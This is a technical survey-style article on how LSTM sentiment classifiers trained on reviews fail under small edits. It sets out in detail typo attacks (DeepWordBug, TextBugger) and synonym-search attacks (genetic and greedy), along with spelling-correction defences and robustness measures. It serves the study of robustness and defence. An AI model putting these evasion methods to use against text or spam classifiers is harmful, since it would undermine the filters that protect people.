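# How LSTM Sentiment Classifiers Trained on Reviews Fail Under Small, Meaning-Preserving Edits

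## How an LSTM classifies a review, and what counts as a small edit

Sentiment classification is the task of telling from a text alone whether its writer liked the thing described. Customer reviews became the standard material because there are millions of them and most come with a rating, which serves as the correct answer. In the two-way version of the task, a program labels each review positive or negative. One widely studied program of this kind is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it reads a text in order, one word or character at a time, and after each one updates an internal state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far.

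These networks do well on ordinary test reviews but can fail almost completely on slightly altered ones. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, trained a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions) on IMDB film reviews and measured 89.1% accuracy on the test set. When each of three search programs replaced words with near-synonyms, accuracy fell to between 0.2% and 1.6%.

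### From words to a label

The classifier first splits a review into tokens, the units that the network reads one at a time. Leaving punctuation aside, the review "Great, quiet blender." becomes "great", "quiet" and "blender". A word-level classifier has a fixed vocabulary, a numbered list of words, and each token gets the number of its entry. A token without an entry, such as a rare brand name or the misspelling "graet", usually gets the number of UNK, a single token that stands in for every missing word. The network then receives the same input for "graet" as for the brand name.

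Some classifiers don't use UNK. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, delete every word outside a vocabulary of 50,000. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant on the raw bytes of Amazon reviews, so it has no word vocabulary and receives a misspelled word as a different sequence of bytes.

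The third step replaces each number with a word vector. Bouri and Saoud use 300-number vectors from GloVe, a public set computed from which words occur near each other in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and these can include words of opposite sentiment, such as "good" and "bad".

The vectors then enter the LSTM in order. At position $t$ the network holds two lists of numbers from the position before: the cell state $c_{t-1}$, which is its longer-term store, and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which is the summary available to the rest of the network. The new word updates both:

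$$c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t$$

$$h_t = o_t * \tanh(c_t)$$

The asterisk means multiplication entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ holds numbers between 0 and 1 and sets how much of each old entry survives: 1 keeps it whole, 0 erases it. The cell gate $g_t$ holds the candidate new content, between −1 and 1, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of that content enters the store. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the store shows in the hidden state, after tanh has squeezed each entry into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes every gate afresh at every word. For the forget gate the formula is

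$$f_t = \sigma(W_f v_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

where $v_t$ is the current word vector, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $W_f$, $U_f$ and $b_f$. The other gates have the same form with weights of their own, except that $g_t$ uses tanh in place of $\sigma$.

As an invented example, suppose one entry of the cell state is 0.60 after "great", and "quiet" produces a forget gate of 0.95, an input gate of 0.50 and new content of 0.40. The entry becomes 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.77. With an output gate of 0.90, the matching entry of the hidden state is 0.90 × tanh(0.77), or about 0.58. Replacing "quiet" with "silent" changes the input vector, which changes all three gates and the new content. The changed hidden state also feeds into the gates for "blender", so the edit alters that word's effect even though the word itself is the same.

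The last step is to turn the hidden state into a label. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, write the classifier's raw score, the logit, as $w^T h_t + b$. The classifier multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. The label is positive if the logit is above zero and negative if it is below. Applying $\sigma$ to the logit turns it into a probability, so a logit of 1.8 corresponds to an 86% probability of positive. The formula works on the state after any word, so it also gives a running score in the middle of a review.

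### Last state or average

Classifiers differ in which hidden states they feed into that final formula. Some use only the state after the last word, including the networks that Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analyzed in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*. The BiLSTM of Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, similarly uses the last state of each of its two passes. Other classifiers average the hidden states over all positions. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked an LSTM of this kind with 128 units and 90% test accuracy on IMDB, and Jia and colleagues also average the states of their BiLSTM.

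This affects how much a single word counts. In a last-state classifier, a word's contribution must survive every later update to affect the result. With the simple readout above, averaging the states is equivalent to averaging the running scores after each word. In a network that reads left to right, an early word that permanently shifts the state therefore counts in nearly all of those scores, while the last word counts in only one. A finding about the dissected networks may not hold for the ones that Alzantot and colleagues attacked. However, Bouri and colleagues list accuracies of 0.2% to 1.6% under attack for an undefended BiLSTM that uses only last states, so averaging is not the cause of the fragility.

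### The review collections

Four collections of English reviews supply most of the measurements, and in three of them the label comes from the reviewer's own rating. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the two-way Amazon and Yelp sets in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Yelp is a site for reviews of restaurants and other businesses). Their Amazon source held 34.7 million product reviews from 18 years. In *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an earlier report on the same project, Zhang and LeCun counted one and two stars as negative and four and five as positive. They dropped three-star reviews because some are not clearly either. For Yelp, the later paper lists one and two stars as negative and three and four as positive, which is probably a slip because it would leave out every five-star review.

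Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* is usually called IMDB. According to its README on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, negative reviews have a score of 4 out of 10 or lower, and positive reviews have a score of 7 or higher. No film has more than 30 reviews, and the training and test halves cover different films, so a classifier gains little from memorising the names of actors or characters.

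Socher, Perelygin and colleagues built the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (2013) by splitting 11,855 sentences from film reviews into 215,154 phrases and having three human judges rate each phrase. The two-way version leaves out the neutral sentences, and *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) lists the sizes.

| Collection (two-way version) | Training texts | Test texts | Length | Figures from |
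|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3,600,000 | 400,000 | 100 to 1,014 characters | Zhang and colleagues; Zhang and LeCun |
| Yelp | 560,000 | 38,000 | about 175 words on average | Zhang and colleagues; Maheswaranathan and colleagues |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 25,000 | 229 words on average | Stanford; Alzantot and colleagues |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 6,920 | 1,821 | 17 words on average | *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* |

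Experimenters often shorten the texts further. Alzantot and colleagues, for instance, cut IMDB reviews to 100 words.

An LSTM's accuracy on unedited text varies considerably between collections. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' best LSTMs reached 95.05% on Yelp, 86.93% on IMDB and 80.09% on the Treebank, and Zhang and colleagues measured 93.9% on Amazon. The Amazon, IMDB and two-way Treebank sets exclude middling opinions, so most of their reviews are clear cases. Lukewarm reviews are therefore a poor explanation for a sharp drop in accuracy under small edits.

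### The set of allowed edits

Jia and colleagues give a precise rule for which edits count as small. For a review $x$ and a position $i$, $S(x,i)$ is the set of words allowed at that position, always including the original word. An edited review is any text that takes one word from each set. The definition also covers typos if $S(x,i)$ contains misspellings of the word at position $i$. It does not cover inserting or deleting whole words.

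To fill the sets, Jia and colleagues start with a word's eight nearest neighbours, within a maximum distance, among "counter-fitted" word vectors. These vectors have been adjusted so that antonyms lie far apart, which is meant to keep "bad" off the list for "good". The researchers then use a language model, a program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, to check each candidate in context, with six words on either side. They keep a candidate if it lowers the natural logarithm of the passage's probability by no more than 5, which allows the passage to become up to about 150 times less probable.

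Jia and colleagues compute each word's set of allowed substitutes from the original review. The earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues recomputed the neighbours after each change, so the same word could change several times and drift from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues also found that chains of neighbours connect 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", so repeated changes could reverse a word's meaning. A further 24,389 words have no neighbours.

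Words outside the vocabulary also have no substitutes, so Jia and colleagues delete them. Otherwise, a network could get a high robustness score by relying on words that the rules don't allow anyone to edit. These rules only approximate the real requirement, that a human reader would still give the edited review the same label.

A toy case shows how the sets combine. Give each word of "great quiet blender" three options, and suppose, much more simply than in an LSTM, that the classifier adds up one score per word:

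| Original | First substitute | Second substitute |
|---|---|---|
| great +1.2 | terrific +0.9 | fine +0.4 |
| quiet +0.5 | silent +0.2 | hushed −0.2 |
| blender +0.1 | mixer 0.0 | liquidiser −0.3 |

Three options at each of three positions make 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 texts. The original scores +1.8. The six texts with one word changed and the twelve with two changed all stay positive, the lowest at +0.3. Of the eight texts with all three words changed, only "fine hushed liquidiser" turns negative, at −0.1. The review counts as vulnerable even though the classifier is right on the other 26 texts.

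If a classifier only adds up word scores, you can find the worst text by picking the lowest-scoring option for each word. This doesn't work for an LSTM, because a word's effect depends on the state left by the earlier words. Trying every combination would find the worst text, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. Sixty-five words with three options each give about 10^31 texts, which is also the median for an IMDB review under the rules of Jia and colleagues. Their largest case has 10^271. Checking 10^31 texts at a million per second would take about 3 × 10^17 years.

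### Three measures of robustness

A long review has too many possible versions to check them all, so researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches the allowed edits for one that changes the label. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified reviews on which the search succeeds. Alzantot and colleagues tested a genetic search, which recombines and mutates altered texts, on 1,000 correctly classified IMDB reviews. The search could change up to 20% of the words in a review, and its success rate was 97%.

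Accuracy under attack is the share of test reviews that the classifier still labels correctly after the search. Jia and colleagues measure it on 1,000 random test reviews, so reviews the classifier mislabelled before the attack count as errors. Their undefended LSTM scored 6.9%. By this measure, a classifier with accuracy $a$ before the attack and an attack success rate of $s$ has accuracy $a(1-s)$ under attack. Alzantot and colleagues' 90% accuracy and 97% success rate would give about 2.7%.

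Bouri and colleagues use a different denominator, counting only reviews that the classifier got right before the attack, so their figure for accuracy under attack is $1-s$. This is why a specially trained BiLSTM in their results can have 88.4% accuracy on unedited IMDB reviews and 92.4% under one of the attacks. Over all test reviews, the second number would be about 82%. The choice of denominator hardly matters for undefended networks, whose accuracy is close to zero either way, but it can shift a comparison between defences by several points. For older defences, Bouri and colleagues list the same figures as Bouri and Saoud, who describe their 1,000 reviews only as randomly sampled, so one table may mix the two conventions.

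Certified accuracy is the share of test reviews that a model provably classifies correctly under every allowed edit. Jia and colleagues prove this with interval bounds, which are ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network can reach under those edits. The undefended LSTM had a certified accuracy of 0.0%.

The goal is to measure true worst-case accuracy, which is the share of reviews that the classifier labels correctly in every allowed version. It can be no higher than accuracy under attack, because an attack may miss an edit that causes an error. In the toy case, a search limited to two swaps would miss the error in the blender review and count the review as safe. True worst-case accuracy can be no lower than certified accuracy, because a proof covers every allowed version. It can be higher, because interval bounds include combinations of values that no actual text produces, so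 a proof can fail on a review that is in fact safe. For the undefended LSTM on IMDB, true worst-case accuracy is between 0.0% and 6.9%.

That range is valid only when both numbers are computed on the same reviews and the same sets $S(x,i)$. A certificate does not cover substitutions with words outside those sets, and Bouri and Saoud object that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, which a real defender would not.

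### Why researchers still use LSTMs

LSTMs are no longer the strongest classifiers for this task. Bouri and Saoud measured 92.1% on IMDB with BERT, a larger network pretrained on general text. Researchers still study LSTMs in 2026 because they are small enough to analyze in detail and to prove things about. The BiLSTM in *S-GBT* has 64 hidden units in each direction and about 187,000 weights, not counting its word vectors. Bouri and colleagues use the two cell equations above to derive explicit limits on how much a change in the cell's inputs can alter one update.

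Certifying a large language model requires a less direct method. *CluCERT* (2025) generates 1,000 altered copies of each input sentence, taken from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and bases its guarantee on the model's answers to them. An LSTM's smaller size also makes its internal workings easier to study. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could record every entry of an LSTM's hidden state at every word of 1,000 test reviews, and then look for the few directions in which it moved.

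## Typos: how one wrong letter hides a word from the classifier

A word-level LSTM has no vocabulary entry for the misspelling "beuatiful", so it receives the unknown-word token UNK in place of "beautiful". A human reader hardly notices the typo. If most of the review's praise came from "beautiful", swapping two letters can be enough to change the predicted label.

### What each kind of network receives

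For a word-level network, it hardly matters which letter is wrong. If "beautiful" is changed only between its first and last letters, swapping two neighbouring letters gives 6 different strings, dropping one letter gives 7, and inserting one gives 201. None of these 214 strings is an English word, so the network normally receives UNK for all of them.

In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) attacked a word-level BiLSTM with four kinds of letter edit. The kind of edit made little difference to the model's accuracy. They also trained networks with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words. The larger vocabularies gave no real protection, because a longer list of correctly spelled words still leaves out their misspellings.

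Some typos turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, so the classifier does not replace it with UNK. If "bored" loses its "o", the network receives the vector for "bred". Gao and colleagues consider such accidents very unlikely, because there are about eight billion possible seven-letter strings and a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. That comparison understates the risk for short words, because a one-letter edit to a short word is much more likely to produce a real word than a random choice of letters is.

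UNK also has a learned vector like any other token, so if words missing from the vocabulary turn up more often in one class, UNK becomes evidence for that class. In a collection of emails that Gao and colleagues examined, 70% of the UNK tokens were in spam.

A character-level network takes letters as input, so each of the 214 misspellings of "beautiful" is a distinct input. The network still receives the letters that are correct, which helps. However, the 214 misspellings can also produce 214 different scores, and an attacker needs only one with the wrong sign.

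### Trying every one-letter edit

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, measured which of these effects is larger. They trained three BiLSTMs on the two-way Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The word-level network looks up a vector for each word. The character-level network instead uses a separate BiLSTM to compute each word's vector from its letters. The combined network joins the two vectors.

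Pruthi and colleagues allowed four edits: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding a letter, and replacing a letter with its neighbour on a QWERTY keyboard. They edited only inner letters, because people can read a word with jumbled letters if the first and last stay in place. Gao and colleagues cite a psychological study in which swapped letters slowed readers by about 11%. Pruthi and colleagues also excluded very common words and words of fewer than four letters, so no edit in their experiment could hide a "not".

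For a single edit, the search tries every allowed change until one flips the label, so the measured accuracy is the true worst case under these rules. Trying every pair of edits would take much longer, so for two edits the search keeps the single change that lowered the classifier's confidence most and then tries every change to the remaining words. This can miss a harmful pair, so the true two-edit accuracies may be lower than those measured.

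Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent after one edit and after two.

| Allowed edit | Word-level | Character-level | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 70.3 | 80.5 |
| Swap | 64.3 / 53.6 | 53.6 / 42.9 | 63.9 / 52.3 |
| Drop | 63.7 / 52.7 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 62.8 / 50.8 |
| Add | 60.0 / 43.2 | 33.8 / 14.8 | 57.8 / 39.8 |
| Keyboard | 60.2 / 42.4 | 40.8 / 22.0 | 58.4 / 40.8 |
| Any of the four | 58.6 / 40.2 | 32.6 / 14.0 | 56.6 / 35.6 |

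A single typo chosen by an attacker flipped 26% of the word-level network's correct labels and 54% of the character-level network's. Two typos flipped 49% and 80%. The character-level network can still read the unchanged letters in a misspelled word, but it also gives the attacker more distinct inputs to try, and this second effect was larger. BERT, which reads words in pieces, dropped from 90.3% to 45.8% accuracy after one edit.

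Insertions and keyboard slips did more damage than swaps and drops, especially to the character-level network. This fits the counts for "beautiful", which insertion can turn into 201 new strings and swapping into only 6. The gap is smaller for the word-level network. Every unknown string becomes the same input to that network, so the gap probably arises because insertions and keyboard slips more often turn a word into another word in its vocabulary.

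Pruthi and colleagues checked whether the edits had changed the sentiment for human readers. Readers' judgements matched the original sentiment for 48 of 50 reviews that the attack had altered and the classifier had mislabelled, and for 49 of 50 unchanged reviews. The sample is too small to rule out a loss of a few percentage points, but that could not explain the drop from 79.2% to 40.2%.

### Choosing which words to misspell

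Trying every edit is practical for Treebank sentences, which average 17 words. For longer reviews, Gao and colleagues designed DeepWordBug, an attack that needs less computation. It ranks the words by their influence on the classifier and misspells the highest-ranked ones. The attacker needs to see the classifier's output score but not its weights.

Gao and colleagues compared four ways to rank the words, and they illustrate three of them with the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". Those three methods score a word by the difference between the classifier's outputs for two texts. The table shows the two texts and the percentage accuracy of a word-level BiLSTM after the attack.

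| Ranking | Texts compared for "favorite" | Amazon (two-way) | Yelp (two-way) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Random order | | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Replace-1 | the full sentence; the same with UNK for "favorite" | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Temporal head | "This is definitely my favorite"; "This is definitely my" | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Temporal tail | "favorite restaurant"; "restaurant" | 42.6 | 34.5 |
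| Combined | head score plus a multiple of the tail score | 36.2 | 46.2 |

The replace-1 score measures in advance what a typo will do to a word-level network. The head score is the jump in the running score when the network reads "favorite". It leaves out the rest of the review, and it produced the weakest of the four attacks on both collections.

A ranking based on the network's gradients, which requires access to its weights, did much worse, leaving accuracy at 86.9% on Amazon and 88.4% on Yelp. Gao and colleagues conclude that gradients measure a word's importance poorly. One plausible reason is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a word vector, while replacing the word with UNK is a large change.

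The accuracies above come from a generous limit of 30 letter edits per review. With one substituted letter per word, that allows up to 30 misspelled words, or about 36% of the average Amazon review in this experiment (83 words) and 23% of the average Yelp review (130 words). A limit of five was enough to change the classifier's prediction for many texts. Gao and colleagues relied on their own judgement that most readers would understand the edited texts. One of their examples, a single sentence from an email, has 14 misspelled words.

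Other tests of DeepWordBug give quite different figures. *Breaking BERT* (2025) reports that an earlier version cut accuracy on IMDB from 87% to 26%. Mathai, Khare and colleagues reran the attack in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020). Against a word-level LSTM, it succeeded on only 25% of IMDB reviews, changing about 20 words per review, and on 52% of Treebank sentences, changing about six words per sentence.

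Mathai and colleagues also found the character-level LSTM harder to fool: attacks succeeded 15% of the time on IMDB and 42% on the Treebank. Pruthi and colleagues found the reverse, and the search method probably explains the difference. DeepWordBug misspells each chosen word at random, without checking which misspelling does the most harm. The unchanged letters then help the character-level network, and the attacker doesn't exploit the many other possible misspellings.

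Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *TextBugger*, do compare alternatives. When their attack has access to an LSTM's weights, it ranks the words by gradient, makes five kinds of change to each word in turn, and keeps the version that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Four of the five are character edits:

- inserting a space ("aw ful")
- deleting an inner letter ("literaly")
- swapping two inner letters ("fooilsh")
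- substituting a look-alike character or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish")

The fifth replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, such as "silly" for "foolish".

The rule by Jia and colleagues doesn't allow inserted spaces, because they turn one token into two. A vocabulary built from web text may include ordinary typos, since they are common on the web, but Li and colleagues suggest that it is less likely to include strings with look-alike characters, such as "fo0lish".

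TextBugger succeeded on 86.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM with 90.7% accuracy. It changed 6.9% of the words, or about 15 in an average review. These figures include word swaps as well as typos, although word swaps were among the less frequent changes when Li and colleagues attacked commercial sentiment services.

In a further test, 297 paid workers labelled a mixture of film reviews and online comments, some with these edits and some without. Their labels matched the original ones for 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They spotted 30% of the planted changes and 38% of the mistakes already in the texts.

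### Random typos and chosen typos

Both groups compared their attacks with changes to randomly chosen words. The table gives the share of correct labels lost. The DeepWordBug figures use the best ranking for each collection.

| Reviews and network | Random words | Chosen words | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, BiLSTM | 1.6% | 62.1% | Gao and colleagues |
| Yelp, BiLSTM | 0.6% | 64.0% | Gao and colleagues |
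| IMDB, LSTM | 0.8% | 86.7% | Li and colleagues |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, LSTM | 1.8% | 80.2% | Li and colleagues |

The number of changes cannot explain the gap between the attacks and their random versions. Gao and colleagues gave each version 30 edits, and Li and colleagues' random version changed more words on IMDB (10%) than their attack did.

A simple calculation shows why random typos have so little effect. Suppose an 83-word review stays positive unless five particular words all become UNK. If 30 random words become UNK, the chance that all five are among them is about 0.5%. An attacker who can rank the words by influence needs only five typos. Real reviews are less tidy, but they also express their opinion more than once, and most of their words have little to do with it. BERT shows the same pattern on the Treebank, where *Adv-BERT* (2020) found that typos in the most influential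 words lowered accuracy to about 50%, while ten typos in the least influential words lowered it by 9%.

Random typos had a larger effect in one experiment. In *On-Device Text Representations Robust To Misspellings via Projections*, Sankar, Ravi and Kozareva (2021) misspelled each word of an Amazon review with a probability of 20%. A word-level BiLSTM lost 8.9 percentage points on the five-star version of the task. Gao and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.9 points on the same task, with 30 random edits per review. The two studies used different networks, and the larger figure is only a rough guide. On two datasets of spoken dialogue and queries, Sankar and colleagues report losses for their word-level BiLSTM that differ by about 8 and 10 points between two experiments at the same typo rate.

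Sankar and colleagues also tested a BiLSTM that received each word as a code of 1,120 binary digits, which a fixed procedure computes from features such as short sequences of letters. One wrong letter affects only a few of those sequences, so the code for a misspelled word stays close to the code for the correct one. This network lost 3.9 points on the Amazon reviews. They tested it only with random typos, and the character-level results of Pruthi and colleagues are a reason not to assume that it would also withstand typos chosen to mislead it.

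### Correcting the spelling first

One remedy is to correct the review before it reaches the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues built a word recogniser to do this. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. Swapping inner letters does not change this representation, so it is the same for "beautiful" and "beuatiful". A small BiLSTM then uses the representation and the surrounding words to predict the intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

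If the recogniser finds no match in its vocabulary, it outputs UNK, and the system needs a fallback, or "back-off". Pass-through back-off passes the original string to the classifier unchanged. Neutral back-off replaces it with a word such as "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Background back-off uses a second recogniser, which was trained on IMDB reviews and has a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

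Pruthi and colleagues used each version to correct text before passing it to the word-level BiLSTM, and compared the versions with After the Deadline, an open-source spelling corrector. The word error rate is the share of words that the corrector gets wrong when every eligible word contains a typo. All figures are percentages.

| Corrector | Word error rate | Accuracy, no edit | One edit | Two edits |
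|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| After the Deadline | 11.2 | 79.3 | 55.8 | 37.0 |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 10.2 | 79.3 | 63.2 | 52.4 |
| Recogniser, background | 6.9 | 78.8 | 59.6 | 49.0 |
| Recogniser, neutral | 10.6 | 80.1 | 63.2 | 54.0 |

Background back-off made by far the fewest mistakes, but it raised one-edit accuracy by only one point. Neutral back-off made the most mistakes of the three recognisers but gave the best protection overall. The classifier did worse with the After the Deadline corrector than with no corrector.

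To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues introduced a measure that they call *sensitivity*. Take a sentence $s$ and its edited versions $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$. Run each through the word recogniser $W$, then convert the result into the numbers that the classifier receives, a step written $V$. Sensitivity is the number of different inputs that come out, divided by $n$, averaged over sentences:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

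Here $\#_u$ counts the distinct items in the list. A high value means the attacker can still give the classifier many different inputs after correction.

A spelling corrector that fixes more typos can protect a classifier less, as an invented example shows. A classifier scores the review "a beguiling, tender film" by adding up word scores: +0.6 for "beguiling", +0.5 for "tender" and 0 for the rest. The attacker tries five misspellings of "beguiling". A background corrector restores the right word four times, but it turns "beguling" into "bungling", which scores −1.3 and brings the total down to −0.8. A neutral corrector recognises none of the five and outputs "a" each time, so the total stays positive at +0.5.

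| Corrector | Words wrong | Different inputs | Sensitivity | Lowest total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 1 of 5 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Neutral | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.5 |

The background corrector is right 80% of the time, but the classifier still gets the review wrong because the attacker can choose "beguling", a typo the corrector gets wrong. The neutral corrector is always wrong, but the classifier still gets the review right because "tender" keeps the total positive. Word error rate misses this difference because it averages over typos, while an attacker picks the worst one.

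The measured sensitivities support this account, though not decisively. The word-level classifier's sensitivity was 13.1% with background back-off and 11.3% with either pass-through or neutral back-off, a small difference. The pattern is clearer for the character-level classifier, whose sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with background back-off and 11.3% with neutral back-off. Its accuracy after one edit rose as sensitivity fell, from 51.6% with pass-through to 53.6% with background and 55.2% with neutral back-off, compared with 32.6% without a corrector. However, the comparison covers only a handful of correctors.

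The word-level network is still more vulnerable to inserted letters than to swapped ones. With neutral back-off, it kept 79.9% accuracy after two swaps, almost its full score, but only 61.2% after two insertions, because an added letter changes the recogniser's count of inner letters.

Two other tests overstate how well spelling correction protects a classifier. Gao and colleagues applied an automatic corrector to altered texts from a four-class task (apparently news articles). Accuracy rose from 12% to 75% when the attack had substituted one letter per word, but reached only 34% when it had deleted two letters per word. Li and colleagues ran Microsoft's spelling checker on altered IMDB reviews, and TextBugger's success rate against Amazon's sentiment service fell from 100% to 21%. In both tests, the attack seems to have altered the texts without taking the corrector into account. Pruthi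 and colleagues instead searched for typos that defeat the corrector and the classifier together, as an attacker who knew about the corrector would.

The same reservation applies to a retraining experiment by Li and colleagues. They added 2,000 altered texts to the training data of their IMDB LSTM. The retrained network mislabelled 11.6% of the altered texts and classified 88.6% of ordinary reviews correctly. The 11.6% figure does not appear to come from a new search for edits that fool the retrained network.

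*Robust Encodings* (2020) takes the idea of low sensitivity further by giving a word and its likely typos one shared token. The classifier then has so few possible inputs that researchers can compute its exact worst-case accuracy instead of estimating it with an attack. But different words can also end up sharing a token. If "bored" and "bred" have a misspelling in common, the simplest version of the method merges them, so the classifier can't distinguish them. The final version balances stability under typos against this loss of information.

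### Natural misspellings and work since 2020

Nearly all of these measurements use artificial typos. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) know of only one public collection of natural misspellings made for research, and it is for machine translation. In the studies they review, natural misspellings usually did less damage than artificial ones. People who make typos by accident don't target the words that matter to a classifier, so an LSTM's accuracy on carelessly typed reviews is probably closer to the figures for random typos than to those for deliberately chosen ones.

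Sperduti and Moreo also reject spelling correction as a complete answer. Many unusual spellings have no single correct form, and some are deliberate. A reviewer writes "goooood" for emphasis, and correcting it to "good" removes evidence of sentiment. Sperduti and Moreo would prefer models that handle misspellings without a separate correction step.

Work on such models has slowed. According to the survey, sentiment analysis was the second most studied task in research on misspellings between 2017 and 2022, after machine translation, but few new defences have appeared since large language models became dominant. Researchers now mostly measure how well those models handle misspellings, and the four main benchmarks that the survey lists all use TextBugger to generate them. Every language model in the tests that the survey covers lost accuracy, and GPT-4 was the most resilient.

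Researchers also still use the edits of Pruthi and colleagues. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) applies their four types of typo to a large collection of web text, at five levels of severity, to compare methods of training language models. Every model receives the same corrupted text, and the paper distinguishes this fixed benchmark from an attack that adapts to each model. A good score is therefore evidence only about random typos.

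## Synonyms: how a search finds the substitutions that change the label

A spelling corrector cannot undo a synonym swap, because the edited review contains no misspellings. The classifier also has a word vector for the substitute, so it doesn't fall back on UNK. A typical IMDB review has too many possible edited versions to try them all, so an attack program tries a small number and uses the classifier's scores to decide what to try next. Most published synonym attacks need only those scores, not the network's weights.

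### The genetic attack

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and randomly changes the results. Alzantot and colleagues applied this method to reviews in 2018. Each candidate is an edited version of the same review, and its fitness is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong label. For a negative review, that is the probability of "positive".

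All substitutions come from one subroutine, Perturb, which has four steps:

1. Pick a word at random, skipping common articles and prepositions. Words with more near neighbours have a higher chance.
2. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, in which antonyms lie far apart, and discard any at a distance of more than 0.5.
3. Use a language model to rank the remaining candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
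4. Try each of the four in the review, and keep the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

Perturb therefore picks the most damaging substitute but leaves the position to chance. The population makes up for this by keeping the lucky choices.

The attack first runs Perturb 60 times on the original review, which produces 60 versions with one changed word each. If the classifier mislabels the fittest version, the search ends. Otherwise, the attack builds a new generation of 60 by copying the fittest version unchanged and making the other 59 from pairs of parents. It draws the parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness. In the crossover step, each child takes the word at each position from one parent or the other with equal chance. In the mutation step, Perturb changes one more word in the child. The search stops after 20 generations if it hasn't found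 a version that the classifier mislabels.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a negative review has three edited versions:

| Version | Substitution | Probability of "positive" | Chance of selection as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "slow" → "sluggish" | 0.35 | 47% |
| B | "plot" → "storyline" | 0.30 | 40% |
| C | "film" → "movie" | 0.10 | 13% |

Versions A and B differ at two positions, so if they become the parents, their child has a one-in-four chance of inheriting both substitutions. A child with both might score 0.45, and a mutation that adds 0.06 would flip the label. Version C rarely becomes a parent, so its useless substitution tends to disappear.

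A full run calls Perturb 1,240 times and queries the classifier up to about 5,000 times to compare substitutes. Successful attacks on IMDB reviews took an average of 43.5 seconds on a single graphics processor.

### From "terrible" to "horrific"

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a review containing the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Their LSTM labelled it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The LSTM then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence, although "horrific acting" is at least as harsh a judgement as "terrible acting".

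The five substitutions raised the score from about −1.27 to +0.40 in logits, a change of 1.7. Another negative review needed only one substitution. The LSTM initially labeled it negative with 50.5% confidence, and replacing "trite" with "petty" made it 63.0% positive, a change of about 0.55 logits. The number of substitutions an attack needs depends on how far the review's score starts from the decision boundary and how much the available synonyms change that score.

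In the full IMDB test, the attack succeeded 97% of the time, changing an average of 14.7% of the words, within the 20% limit. Human readers usually still gave the edited reviews their original label. Retraining the LSTM on such reviews did not make it more robust.

For comparison, Alzantot and colleagues applied Perturb repeatedly to a single version of each review. This greedy baseline succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The gap shows that a population helps when the program picks positions at random. It overstates the advantage over greedy searches in general, because a greedy search can choose its positions instead of picking them at random.

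### Greedy searches that choose the position

*Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for these substitutions. At each step, the search considers replacing each word in the review with any of its 15 nearest neighbours in a set of counter-fitted word vectors, and it makes the substitution that most raises the wrong label's probability. It stops when that probability reaches 70% or when it has changed half of the words. The edited text's probability under a language model trained on the same reviews must also stay within a factor of about 7 of the original's.

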